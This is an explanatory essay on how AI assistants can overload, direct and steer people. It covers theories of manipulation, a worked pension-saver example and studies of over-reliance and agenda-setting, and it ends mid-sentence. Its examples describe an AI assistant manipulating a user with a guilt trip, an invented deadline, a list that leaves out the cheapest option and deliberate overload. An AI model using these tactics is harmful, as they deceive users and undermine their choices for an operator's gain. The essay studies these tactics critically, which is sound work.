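# How AI systems can overload, direct and steer people, and what that means for human agency

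## What is human agency, and which kinds of influence undermine it?

Human agency is a person's capacity to form aims, weigh options and act on their own judgement. AI systems affect that capacity because they now do part of the work that comes before a decision. Chatbots answer questions and give advice, search engines summarise what they find, and recommender systems select which videos, products or other items a user sees next. The user still decides, but using material that a system has chosen, ordered and worded.

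Critics fear that AI systems can harm human agency in three ways. A system can overload people, or do so much of their thinking that they stop using their own judgement. It can set their agenda by determining which issues and options reach them. Or it can steer them towards choices that suit its operator or serve its training objective. These kinds of influence existed before AI. Newspapers set agendas, salespeople steer customers, and insurance policies overload nearly all readers with small print. Not every influence threatens agency, because good judgement includes being willing to let others change your mind. Assessing the evidence on AI therefore calls for an account of what agency requires and which influences damage it.

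### Desires that a person endorses

Much of the modern discussion goes back to a 1971 paper by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who started from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Sider defines the terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that actually produces the action, and a second-order volition is the wish that a particular desire be one's will. Frankfurt held that people exercise freedom of the will when they bring their will into line with their second-order volitions. The unwilling addict in his example cannot do this. According to teaching notes from Pomona College, the addict takes the drug because he wants it, but this is not the will he wants to have.

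Gerald Dworkin, another American philosopher, used the same two levels to define autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept or change them in the light of higher-order values. Autonomous people, on this view, govern themselves by beliefs and desires that they would endorse on reflection. But a cult or a very good advertiser might shape the reflection too, and then the endorsement is little evidence of autonomy. Dworkin therefore required "procedural independence", meaning that the endorsement must not result from influences such as hypnosis or manipulation. This requirement seems right, but it makes the definition of autonomy depend on a definition of manipulation.

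An account of agency closer to everyday conduct is useful when considering AI systems. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook describes higher-order goals, such as health, a career or a relationship. People choose these goals through deliberate reflection, reconsider them from time to time, and can meet them only by coordinating their actions over months or years. Crook argues that without some notion of such goals, it makes no sense to say that people act against their own interests. An economist who infers preferences from behaviour alone has to count every uncoerced hour on a video site as an hour the viewer wanted to spend there.

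### Kinds of influence

*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) starts with a loose description of manipulation as getting people to do something they were not initially inclined to do. This description is too broad because it also covers persuading people with good arguments, as when an AI assistant gives someone a good reason to choose a cheaper pension fund than the one they had in mind.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives working definitions, close to common usage, for a set of Google DeepMind experiments. Rational persuasion openly pursues its goal with facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if the listener examines the case and finds it sound. Manipulation circumvents or weakens the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a known bias. Deception, which the paper treats as a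 special case of manipulation, deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion forcibly restricts the options, as when Anna's provider freezes her savings until she signs. Nudging changes the choice architecture, meaning how the options are presented, including their order, wording and defaults. A form that arrives with one fund already ticked is a nudge, because Anna can easily untick it.

Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for any attempt to change a belief or behaviour, which makes manipulation one kind of persuasion, while many philosophers reserve the word for reasoned argument. The wide sense is more useful for interpreting experiments, and the narrow sense can be called "rational persuasion".

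Philosophers have reached no consensus on which psychological mechanisms turn a nudge into manipulation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "nudge" for subtle, non-coercive influences meant to help people choose better. Some nudges only make information easier to understand, while others work through biases. For example, patients seem more willing to have an operation when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% fatality rate, and a surgeon can exploit that.

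### Hidden influence or faulty states of mind

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), an influential account focused on online platforms, defines manipulation as hidden influence. Such influence moves people without their awareness and, in a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, "in a way they couldn't easily become aware of." The paper argues that the deeper harm of manipulation is its challenge to autonomy, beyond any money that people lose. The account is attractive because it explains this harm. If autonomy requires critical reflection on what moves us, hidden influence undermines it because we can't reflect on an influence we don't notice.

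In a 1996 paper, Robert Noggle argued that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating people means trying to make theirs fall short of those ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something of little relevance to the choice.

The two accounts differ on whether an open guilt trip is manipulation. Suppose the assistant tells Anna that a mother who loved her children would not risk becoming a burden to them, and that she should therefore take the guaranteed fund. Anna sees that the assistant is trying to make her feel guilty, but she still feels far guiltier than the facts warrant, and she signs. Noggle can call this manipulation because her guilt is out of proportion. On the hidden-influence account it is not manipulation, and a defender can accept that result on the grounds that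 Anna knew about the pressure and could weigh it, so she made the decision herself, even though she was moved by bad reasons. Noggle's account is closer to how people ordinarily use the word in this case.

Nagging is a hard case for his account because it can wear people down without giving them a false belief or misplaced emotion. In 2025 he widened the account into a "Mistake Account", under which pressure counts as manipulation when it makes people act against their better judgement. Whether nagging does this is still disputed.

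The two accounts have different implications for labeling. If concealment is the whole problem, a clear label ("this assistant earns a commission on the guaranteed fund") should solve it. But if the problem is the faulty state, a label helps only to the extent that it restores sound beliefs and proportionate emotions, and Anna may read it and feel just as guilty. The broader working definition, influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning, covers both concealment and the guilt trip.

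Software raises the question of whether manipulation requires intent. An algorithm that tests many versions of a notification and keeps whichever sells most may settle on wording that we would call manipulative if a salesperson had chosen it, although no one did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have proposed dropping the requirement of intent, keeping it and denying that the algorithm manipulates, or speaking of "manipulation-like" influence. Michael Klenk suggests instead that manipulating someone means influencing them without regard for whether the method reveals reasons to them. His proposal seems the most useful for AI, because an investigator can check what a company optimised for and what it ignored without settling whether a model has intentions.

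### Four answers to one question

Anna's assistant could reply to her in four ways. In the plainest, it compares the fees, risks and past returns of several funds, recommends one, and shows where the figures come from. This may change her mind completely without threatening her agency, even if the fund later does badly, because she could examine the case and reject it. But the assistant has to choose its facts fairly as well as state them truthfully, because true facts can mislead when they are picked to favour one side.

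In another version, the assistant gives Anna forty pages on holdings, tax treatment and currency exposure. Nothing in them is false, but working memory is limited, and she gives up and takes the fund at the top. If the operator knew that tired customers do this and put its own product there, this is fairly clearly manipulation. If the model is merely long-winded, it would be odd to say that anyone manipulated her, but she has still lost much of her control over the decision. Influences such as overload can therefore weaken agency without being manipulation.

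The assistant could also leave out the cheapest fund, so that Anna reasons well about the wrong set of options. This agenda-setting route may be the hardest of the four for her to detect, because nothing in the reply looks wrong. Every shortlist omits something, so what matters is the reason for the omission. Anna would presumably accept a rule that drops funds closed to new savers, but object to one that drops funds paying no commission.

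Finally, the assistant invents a deadline, telling Anna that the offer closes at midnight. This is steering by deception, which is wrong on both the hidden-influence account and Noggle's. Anna acquires a false belief and a misplaced fear, she does not know that the deadline is made up, and she loses the days in which she might have asked someone else.

### The neutrality objection

Defenders of nudging reply to much of this that no presentation is neutral. A doctor who gives both the survival and fatality rates must give one first, a cafeteria manager must put something at eye level, and an assistant that names four funds must name one first. They argue that if people cannot escape influence, it cannot be wrong to choose that influence deliberately.

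A story about a crowded subway car is the usual answer to the objection that influence is permissible because it is unavoidable. Jones is travelling to a job interview, and the passengers around him cannot help bumping into one another. He notices a rival candidate near the exit and deliberately bumps him onto the platform just as the door closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse this bump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that, in the same way, the fact that non-rational influences always surround us does not by itself license anyone to use them on purpose. The story refutes the inference from "unavoidable" to "permissible", but it does not show which deliberate arrangements are wrong. The objection keeps some force there, because somebody must still decide what goes at the top of a list.

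A related objection is that people often serve their own aims better by delegating decisions, for example to doctors or accountants. Anna may want a decent retirement but have no wish to learn about bond yields. If she leaves the choice to a competent assistant, she gains time for the things she cares about and probably a better pension, so it would be unreasonable to say that her agency has shrunk. The philosopher Sarah Buss goes further, arguing that even manipulation typically leaves the target to make her own choice and that much of it is benign. Her main example is the cultivation of romantic love. One reply is that false beliefs about how to reach their ends make people less able to reach them. After the fictitious deadline, Anna still chooses, but her choice no longer reliably serves her aim.

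Good arrangements differ from bad ones mainly in how transparent they are, how easily they can be reversed, and whether a person delegates a decision or surrenders it. An arrangement is transparent if Anna can find out why this fund came first, and reversible if she can easily undo her choice. A provider that lets her join with one tap but leave only by post has added what Sunstein calls sludge, friction that discourages people from choosing something. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, list four requirements for effective human oversight: the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, the authority to act, and procedures for contesting and repairing what went wrong. The list was meant for people supervising AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf), but it fits Anna too. If she can see what the assistant did with her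 savings and reverse it, she has delegated the decision, but if she can do neither, she has come close to surrendering it.

The last consideration is whose interests the arrangement serves, and Crook offers a usable test for this. A system is adversarial towards a user if it behaves as if it were maximising a score that depends on the user acting against her higher-order goals. An act goes against a goal if it makes the goal less likely to be achieved than some reasonable alternative would have. An assistant whose score rises with the fees Anna pays, at the expense of her retirement, meets this definition whatever its designers intended. None of the three considerations settles every case, since people can leave defaults in place for decades even when they are reversible, and a friend who means well can still manipulate someone.

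### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done by the way someone exerts influence. In their view, manipulation always involves process harm because it is an attempt to subvert a person's deliberation. Outcome harm follows only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person.

Process harm and outcome harm can occur separately. If the false deadline frightens Anna into choosing the cheapest fund, she suffers a process harm but ends up better off financially. If honest advice leads her to choose a fund that later performs badly, she suffers an outcome harm but no process harm. The financial losses can be large. A pot of £50,000 left for 25 years grows to about £169,000 at 5% a year and about £133,000 at 4%, so a fund that costs her one extra percentage point a year leaves her with about £36,000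 less.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation always wrongs its target. Few think it is wrong only when it does damage, since people also object to being manipulated for their own good. But some hold that the presumption against it can disappear entirely, as with a feint in sport, and Shlomo Cohen argues that it is not even typically bad, because much of it merely smooths social life. The distinction between manipulation and the harm it causes also matters in law, where some rules cover only manipulation that causes or threatens serious harm. Researchers can look for manipulative tactics in a transcript, but to find any resulting harm they have to follow what people believe and do afterwards.

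### How to read an experiment on influence

To test whether the false deadline works, a researcher can have a computer randomly assign customers to a pushy assistant or a patient one. The assistants' existing customers may already differ in age, wealth or nervousness, whereas random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups at the start. A later difference too large to be explained by chance must therefore come from the assistant they met.

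The meaning of a measured effect depends on the control group. If its members read nothing, the assistant's effect includes everything it told people, whereas if they read the same facts on a page, the effect is only what conversation adds. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group static information cards, which also favoured one side, and asked everyone to rate their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. They call this measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy, because a changed belief may come from good arguments as well as bad ones. To tell whether the system manipulated people, researchers also have to look at how it changed their beliefs.

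Preregistration means that researchers publish their hypothesis, sample size, outcome measures and analysis plan before they collect data. It guards against selective reporting. Even if a treatment does nothing, someone who tests twenty independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result, and readers who see only that result will think the treatment works.

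Studies usually report effects in percentage points. If 40% of the control group choose the guaranteed fund and 48% of those who saw the false deadline do, the effect is 8 percentage points, or eight more people in every hundred. Describing the same result as a 20% increase over the control group makes it sound more dramatic and is a common source of exaggeration. On a belief scale, an effect of 8 points means that the groups' average answers differed by 8 points, which could reflect a small shift in many people or a large one in a few.

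Finally, the confidence interval shows how precise the estimate is. For two shares p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the standard error of the difference is √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂), and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true effect. With 500 people in each group, the 8-point effect has an interval from roughly 2 to 14 points, so the deadline probably works but might work only slightly. With 5,000 in each group, the interval narrows to between 6 and 10. With 100 in each, it runs from about −6 to 22, which is consistent with both a large effect and no effect.

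## How do overload and reliance on AI weaken people's own judgement?

Overload and over-reliance weaken judgement in opposite ways, and reducing one can increase the other. Anna, the pension saver, gave up on forty pages of fund details because she ran out of attention. A one-line recommendation from the assistant would have spared her the reading but given her nothing to check, and she might have accepted it without thinking. Either way, she would end up with a fund she had not assessed.

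### Too much material

Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on working memory, where people hold and combine information while they think. Psychologists often put working memory's capacity at around four unfamiliar items. The educational psychologist John Sweller built cognitive load theory on this limit. In a 1988 paper, he argued that novices who work backwards from a problem's goal have to keep in mind the goal, any sub-goals, their current position and the gap between that position and the goal. Even if they reach the answer, they may have too little capacity left to learn the pattern that would make the next problem easier.

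Later versions of the theory separate intrinsic load, which depends on how many elements a person must consider together, from extraneous load, which comes from poor presentation. Anna's choice has a high intrinsic load because its elements interact. A fee matters more over 25 years than over five, and tax relief can change which fund is cheapest. If the assistant puts the fees on page 3 and the tax rules on page 31, it adds extraneous load because Anna has to remember the figures. An accountant would cope better because knowing the patterns lets her treat several facts as one.

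Help can still improve learning. Novices often learn more from studying worked solutions than from solving equivalent problems themselves, though this advantage shrinks, and can reverse, as they gain expertise. The main weakness of cognitive load theory is how researchers measure load. They usually ask people how much effort they made, or infer a high load from the poor performance that the load is supposed to explain.

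The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, predicts how overloaded people judge a message. People with the motivation and capacity to think a message through respond mainly to the quality of its arguments, while people who lack either rely more on cues, such as how expert the source seems, how fluently the message reads or how long it is. In a 1976 experiment, Petty, Wells and Brock had students listen to a message while keeping track of marks that flashed on a screen. The distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong arguments less so, so a shortage of attention makes people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones.

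Length can work as a cue in the same way. Petty and Cacioppo reported in 1984 that students with little at stake agreed more with nine arguments than with three, even when the arguments were weak, while students with more at stake went by quality. These experiments used short messages about campus policy, so applying them to chatbots takes some extrapolation, though it seems reasonable. Long, fluent prose also used to take effort to write, so it was some evidence of how much the writer knew. Language models make it almost effortless to produce, whether or not the content is right, so length has become a less reliable cue at a time when people have more text to get through.

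A more popular claim is that every decision uses up a mental resource, so that people choose worse as the day goes on. Evidence for this "decision fatigue" has replicated poorly. The best-known example is a 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, in which the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero within a session and recovered after a meal break. Critics replied that the order of cases was not random, and that prisoners without lawyers, who win less often, tended to come up just before the break. The underlying laboratory theory, that self-control draws on a limited supply, has also replicated poorly. A 2016 replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, and a 2021 replication in 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants found 0.06, both close to zero. Andersson and colleagues (2025)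 also found no evidence of decision fatigue in the decisions of nurses on a Swedish telephone health line.

So forty pages can overload Anna even at nine in the morning, but there is little reason to think that a day of small choices makes her easier to steer in the evening.

### Too much help

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to an outside aid, as people do with shopping lists and calculators. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, distinguish it from "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts the system's answer as their own with hardly any scrutiny. Someone who offloads hands over part of the task but keeps control of the reasoning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of mathematics students, uses this distinction to explain why calculators, spreadsheets and search engines did not cause the loss of retained knowledge that it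 reports for generative AI. The earlier tools did the arithmetic or found the page, but the student still had to work out what to do with the result.

Shaw and Nave tested their idea in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people. Each person worked on seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say it costs 10.

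In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others, each with a short explanation. People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People working alone got 45.8% of the problems right. People with access to ChatGPT got 71.0% right when the chatbot was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those who worked alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

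The 79.8% figure overstates the damage. More than half of the answers people gave unaided were also wrong, so many of those who followed the chatbot into error would have been wrong without it. The fall in accuracy, about 14 points, is a better measure. People consulted the chatbot on only 53% of the problems where it was wrong. If it made no difference to the others, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the problems where they did consult it. That is still a large effect, with roughly one consultation in four turning a right answer into a wrong one.

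Averaged over both kinds of problem, people with access to the chatbot got about 51% right, compared with 46% for those who worked alone. The chatbot improved their scores even though it was wrong half the time, because these problems are hard for people.

Deferring to the chatbot was not obviously foolish either. The participants had probably seen ChatGPT answer many questions correctly, and they had no sign that the researchers had rigged this one. The third experiment partly answers this objection, because money and immediate feedback reduced deference but did not eliminate it. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% in the control group. But they still got only 45.5% right on problems where the chatbot was wrong, compared with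 64.2% on a problem they had to solve without it.

Time pressure connects reliance with overload. In the second experiment, people who had 30 seconds per problem got 32.6% right without the chatbot. Those who used it at least twice under the same limit got 71.3% right when it was correct and 12.1% when it was wrong. A good assistant helps people more than usual when they are in a hurry, but a bad one can leave them with few correct answers.

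"Surrender" may not be the right word for all of this. Shaw and Nave count a case as surrender when someone consults the chatbot and adopts its wrong answer, which happened in 73.2% of consultations where the chatbot was wrong. They infer the thought process from the result, so someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing counts the same as someone who copied the answer without reading.

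### The same habit with a good and a bad system

A simple calculation shows what is at stake in such a habit. The figures are invented. Suppose Anna answers questions about her pension correctly 60% of the time on her own, and follows an AI system 90% of the time. On the remaining 10% she decides for herself. If the system is right 80% of the time, her accuracy is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78, or 78%.

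If the system is slanted towards funds that pay commission, and right only 40% of the time, her accuracy is

0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42, or 42%.

If Anna's own accuracy is *h*, the system's is *a*, and she follows it on a share *f* of questions, she is right *h* + *f*(*a* − *h*) of the time. Her reliance changes her accuracy by the gap between the system's accuracy and her own, multiplied by how often she follows it. The same habit raises her accuracy by 18 percentage points with a better system and lowers it by 18 with a worse one. She may not notice the difference, because both systems write equally fluent replies. An operator could therefore replace the better system with the worse one in an update, and she would carry on as before.

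The formula assumes that she follows right and wrong answers equally often. Suppose instead that she accepts every right answer, catches half of the wrong ones, and answers those questions herself as accurately as she usually does alone. She would then be right 86% of the time with the good system and 58% with the slanted one, only two points lower than with no AI. These figures are a little optimistic, because questions the system gets wrong may be hard for her too. Most of the protection comes from her ability to spot bad answers, which doesn't require using the system less.

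The calculation also explains why a loss of skill can go unnoticed. If months of reliance reduce Anna's own accuracy from 60% to 50%, her accuracy with the good system falls only from 78% to 77%. Her results would show little wrong until the system failed or she had to manage without it. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, cite an older version of this worry, Bainbridge's "irony of automation". When machines take over the routine cases and leave people the exceptions, people lose the practice that developed the judgement they need for those exceptions.

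### What people report about their own thinking

Claims that AI makes people think less draw on three kinds of evidence: what people say about their thinking, how well they perform with the tool, and how well they perform once they no longer have it. Only the third directly measures a loss of ability.

In the best-known self-report study, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of tasks. Respondents said they had thought critically in 59% of these tasks, and generally reported that such thinking took less effort with AI than without it. Those who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, and those more confident in their own ability reported more.

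The survey can't establish that AI reduced anyone's critical thinking, because it has no comparison group and people may trust AI most on routine tasks that need little thought. Less effort also doesn't necessarily mean worse thinking. Many respondents described putting effort into checking instead, and 114 of the 319 mentioned comparing the AI's claims with outside sources. As Lee and colleagues point out, someone who uses a reply without changing a word may have judged carefully that it needed no changes. The survey does show that the link between trust in AI and less scrutiny, which Shaw and Nave found on puzzles, also appears in people's accounts of real work.

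### Brain activity and the essay study

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recorded electrical activity at the scalp while 54 participants wrote essays. Over three sessions, 18 used a chatbot, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tools. In a fourth session with 18 of the participants, former chatbot users wrote unaided and former unaided writers used the chatbot. The researchers reported that chatbot users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. Former chatbot users did not fully recover when they wrote unaided, and the paper called the accumulated effect "cognitive debt".

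Scientists soon warned, in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, against reading too much into such a small experiment. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) detail the problems in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They calculate that the design needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* mentions up to 1,000 statistical tests without making clear how it corrected for them, and it contradicts itself on the direction of one result from the fourth session. Participants in that session also wrote on topics they had met before, so practice could explain some of the changes. Weaker connectivity does not necessarily mean less thinking, since it can also reflect a change of strategy or a shift in attention.

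A more basic problem with the quotation test is that people naturally struggle to quote sentences they didn't write, so a poor result is better evidence of who wrote the essay than of what happened to the writer's mind. The search-engine group also quoted as well as the group with no tools, which counts against the idea that all delegation harms people's thinking later. The study makes it plausible that people engage less with an essay when a chatbot does much of the writing, but it gives very weak evidence of lasting harm.

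### Performance after the AI is gone

Experiments that take the AI away are more informative, because results with and without it can differ greatly. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Access to GPT-4 raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%, compared with students who never had it. Judged by practice scores alone, the students would have seemed to be learning fast. A second version of the tutor, which gave hints instead of solutions, raised practice scores by 127% with no detectable loss in the exam. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar gap for logic puzzles, where people systematically performed better with AI than they later did alone.

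Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. In the first, everyone solved twelve fraction problems, but only some people had a GPT-5 assistant, which already had each solution. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

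Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this result. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants could reach three by copying from the AI, so more of them may have stayed in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by screening everyone with a short test beforehand. The gap narrowed, with the AI group solving 71% of problems and the control group 77%, and the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, which used reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76% of problems and skipped 8%, while the control group solved 89% and skipped 1%. Unaided performance dropped in all three experiments, but the second, better-controlled fraction experiment suggests that the drop is smaller than the first one implied. The evidence that people give up more easily is more mixed.

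How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had similar scores on the opening test, but people chose how to use the AI, so differences in motivation could explain part of the result.

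It's also unclear how much of the drop was lost skill. The control group had just practised on a dozen fraction problems and the AI group had largely not, so some of the difference is missed practice. Participants were not paid for correct answers and may have tried less hard out of annoyance at losing the tool halfway through. Liu and colleagues tested people only once, straight after sessions of 10 to 15 minutes, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

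Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found instead that students learned more when they were allowed to use AI. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and the essays they wrote without AI were somewhat better too. The later test result is imprecise because the sample was small. Its 95% interval, roughly calculated from the sample size alone, just includes zero.

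The difference in setting probably explains much of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes told their students they would have to show what they had learned and paid them based on how well they did. Most of the students then used the chatbot for explanations. Only 9% of those who used AI (about seven people) mainly had it do the work, and their advantage had disappeared a week later. With so few people, this contrast is weak evidence by itself. The trial by Bastani and colleagues is better evidence that the form of help matters, because the researchers, not the students, decided who got answers and who got hints.

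A few studies follow people for longer. Fan describes a 120-person trial by Barcaui, in which unrestricted chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower than traditional learners on a surprise test 45 days later. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. A practice style that suggested reliance on AI was associated with slower progress among ordinary users, but not among those linked to the teams for elite contests. The Codeforces records can't rule out that people who were already losing interest turned to AI.

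Most of these participants were learning something new. For people who already have a skill, the most worrying evidence comes from medicine, where professional judgement affects patients. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish endoscopists who had begun to use AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, they found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes over those months may have contributed to the drop.

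*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students, raises the possibility of a vicious circle in which people delegate a task, get worse at it and so delegate more. No experiment has yet followed people for long enough to test this. Fan seems right to conclude that the evidence supports no claim about whole populations in either direction, since the trials are small and the large sets of usage data don't record what people can do alone. The trials do show that AI help can leave people less capable than practice would have, particularly when it supplies finished answers. They provide much less evidence about decisions like Anna's, which can't be checked against a correct answer.

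### When is delegation worth it?

Offloading frees attention for other things. In a 2015 study by Storm and Stone, people who saved one computer file before studying a second remembered more of the second, apparently because they no longer had to keep the first in mind. The benefit disappeared when they had reason to think the computer might not save the file. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, and they learned more on average. Few people would want to give up calculators to stay in practice at long division, and Anna may feel the same about bond yields.

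A decline in someone's ability to do something without AI therefore does not by itself show that their judgement has suffered. The decline becomes a problem if they still need the skill to notice bad advice, or will need it to learn something harder. Liu and colleagues give the example of fractions, which a calculator can handle but which students need to understand before they can learn algebra.

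A useful trial would randomly assign people to get AI answers, AI hints or no AI for several months, and test them without AI before, afterwards and again after a delay. Fan proposes something close to this, which would link people's usage records to independent tests with their consent. For a question like Anna's, the researchers should also plant some wrong advice and see whether people catch it. If Anna follows good advice far more often than bad, and spends the time she saves on things she cares about, she is delegating well, regardless of how much she still knows about bonds. If she follows both equally and can no longer tell them apart when she tries, she has lost judgement she needs.

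The phrase "when she tries" matters because people may have judgement that they aren't using. In the control group of Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people followed right answers only about 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Among those who received payment and feedback, the gap was more than 34 points. They had only seven problems in which to improve, so they must already have had much of the ability to tell good answers from bad.

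## Can AI systems set what people pay attention to?

People who can spot bad answers can still miss what an answer leaves out. Anna could check every pension fund on her assistant's list and still not learn that the list left out the cheapest one. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot what an election is about may get an accurate account of inflation and immigration and never think about schools.

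Agenda-setting means influencing which issues people think about and consider important. Modern research on it began with Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, who studied undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 US presidential election and published their results in 1972. The issues the news emphasised closely matched those voters named as most important. According to the review *Agenda-Setting and Gatekeeping Theories in the Digital Age of Algorithmic Media* (2026), this supported the hypothesis that the media influence what people think about rather than what they think. The match alone doesn't show that news coverage shaped voters' priorities, since editors also cover what their readers already care about. In the early 1980s, the political scientist Shanto Iyengar and colleagues tested for cause and effect by showing people television news that the researchers had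 edited. Viewers who saw extra stories about a problem, such as weak national defence, came to consider it more important.

Researchers later extended the idea from issues to their attributes. If newspapers focus on one candidate's leadership, readers may start to judge all the candidates by leadership. An AI summary that focuses on a medicine's side effects could work the same way.

In 1962, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made a related argument, that people exercise power by confining public debate to issues that are harmless to them, as well as by winning open disputes. The disputes they might lose then never start, so someone who studied only a town council's decisions would miss this use of power. Audits of AI systems face the same difficulty, because a transcript does not show what was left out. An auditor needs something to compare it with, such as newspaper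 coverage, another search engine or a full list of the parties standing for election. Bachrach and Baratz were writing about people who benefit from keeping issues out of debate, but a ranking algorithm may bury an issue without benefiting anyone.

The claim that AI sets the agenda can mean that a system selects different material than a newspaper or search engine would, that its users change their minds about which issues matter, or that they change their positions on those issues. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A reader might see twice as many stories about crime and still care more about housing, or she might come to see crime as the most important issue without changing her view of how courts should sentence burglars.

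### How to measure an agenda

The usual method is to rank issues by how much attention each source gives them and calculate how well the rankings agree. Suppose a newspaper gives most space to inflation, followed by immigration, health, crime and climate, and a chatbot's answers have the same order except that immigration comes before inflation. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

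where *n* is the number of issues and *d* is the difference between an issue's two ranks. Here two issues differ by one place each and the rest do not differ, so Σd² = 2 and

ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9.

A value of 1 means identical rankings, and −1 means reversed rankings. With only five issues, even 0.9 is modest evidence of a connection. Five issues can be ordered in 120 ways, and five of those orderings match the newspaper's at least this well, so a random ordering would do so about 4% of the time.

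The measure also doesn't account for where in the list two rankings differ. Swapping crime and climate at the bottom would give the same 0.9, although far fewer people read that far. It also leaves out how much coverage each topic gets, so a chatbot that devoted 90% of its answers to inflation could match a newspaper that spread its coverage almost evenly.

Audits of search engines usually compare lists of sources. One measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Two lists of nine web pages with three in common contain 15 distinct pages, so their similarity is 3/15, or 0.2. Another measure, rank-biased overlap, gives more weight to agreement near the top of the lists.

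### Where the selection happens

In a 1950 study, David Manning White examined how a newspaper editor, whom he called "Mr. Gates", chose which agency stories to print. An AI search system spreads this kind of decision over several stages, and often no single person makes it.

The system first retrieves pages that seem relevant, and a page it doesn't retrieve cannot contribute to the answer. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that this step can be narrow. Google's first page typically listed nine or ten results, while GPT-4o-mini with web search, an older and smaller OpenAI model, cited a median of three sources. Website owners affect retrieval too. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary results, were less likely to cite sites that block Google's AI crawler, even though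 the Overviews could still access those sites.

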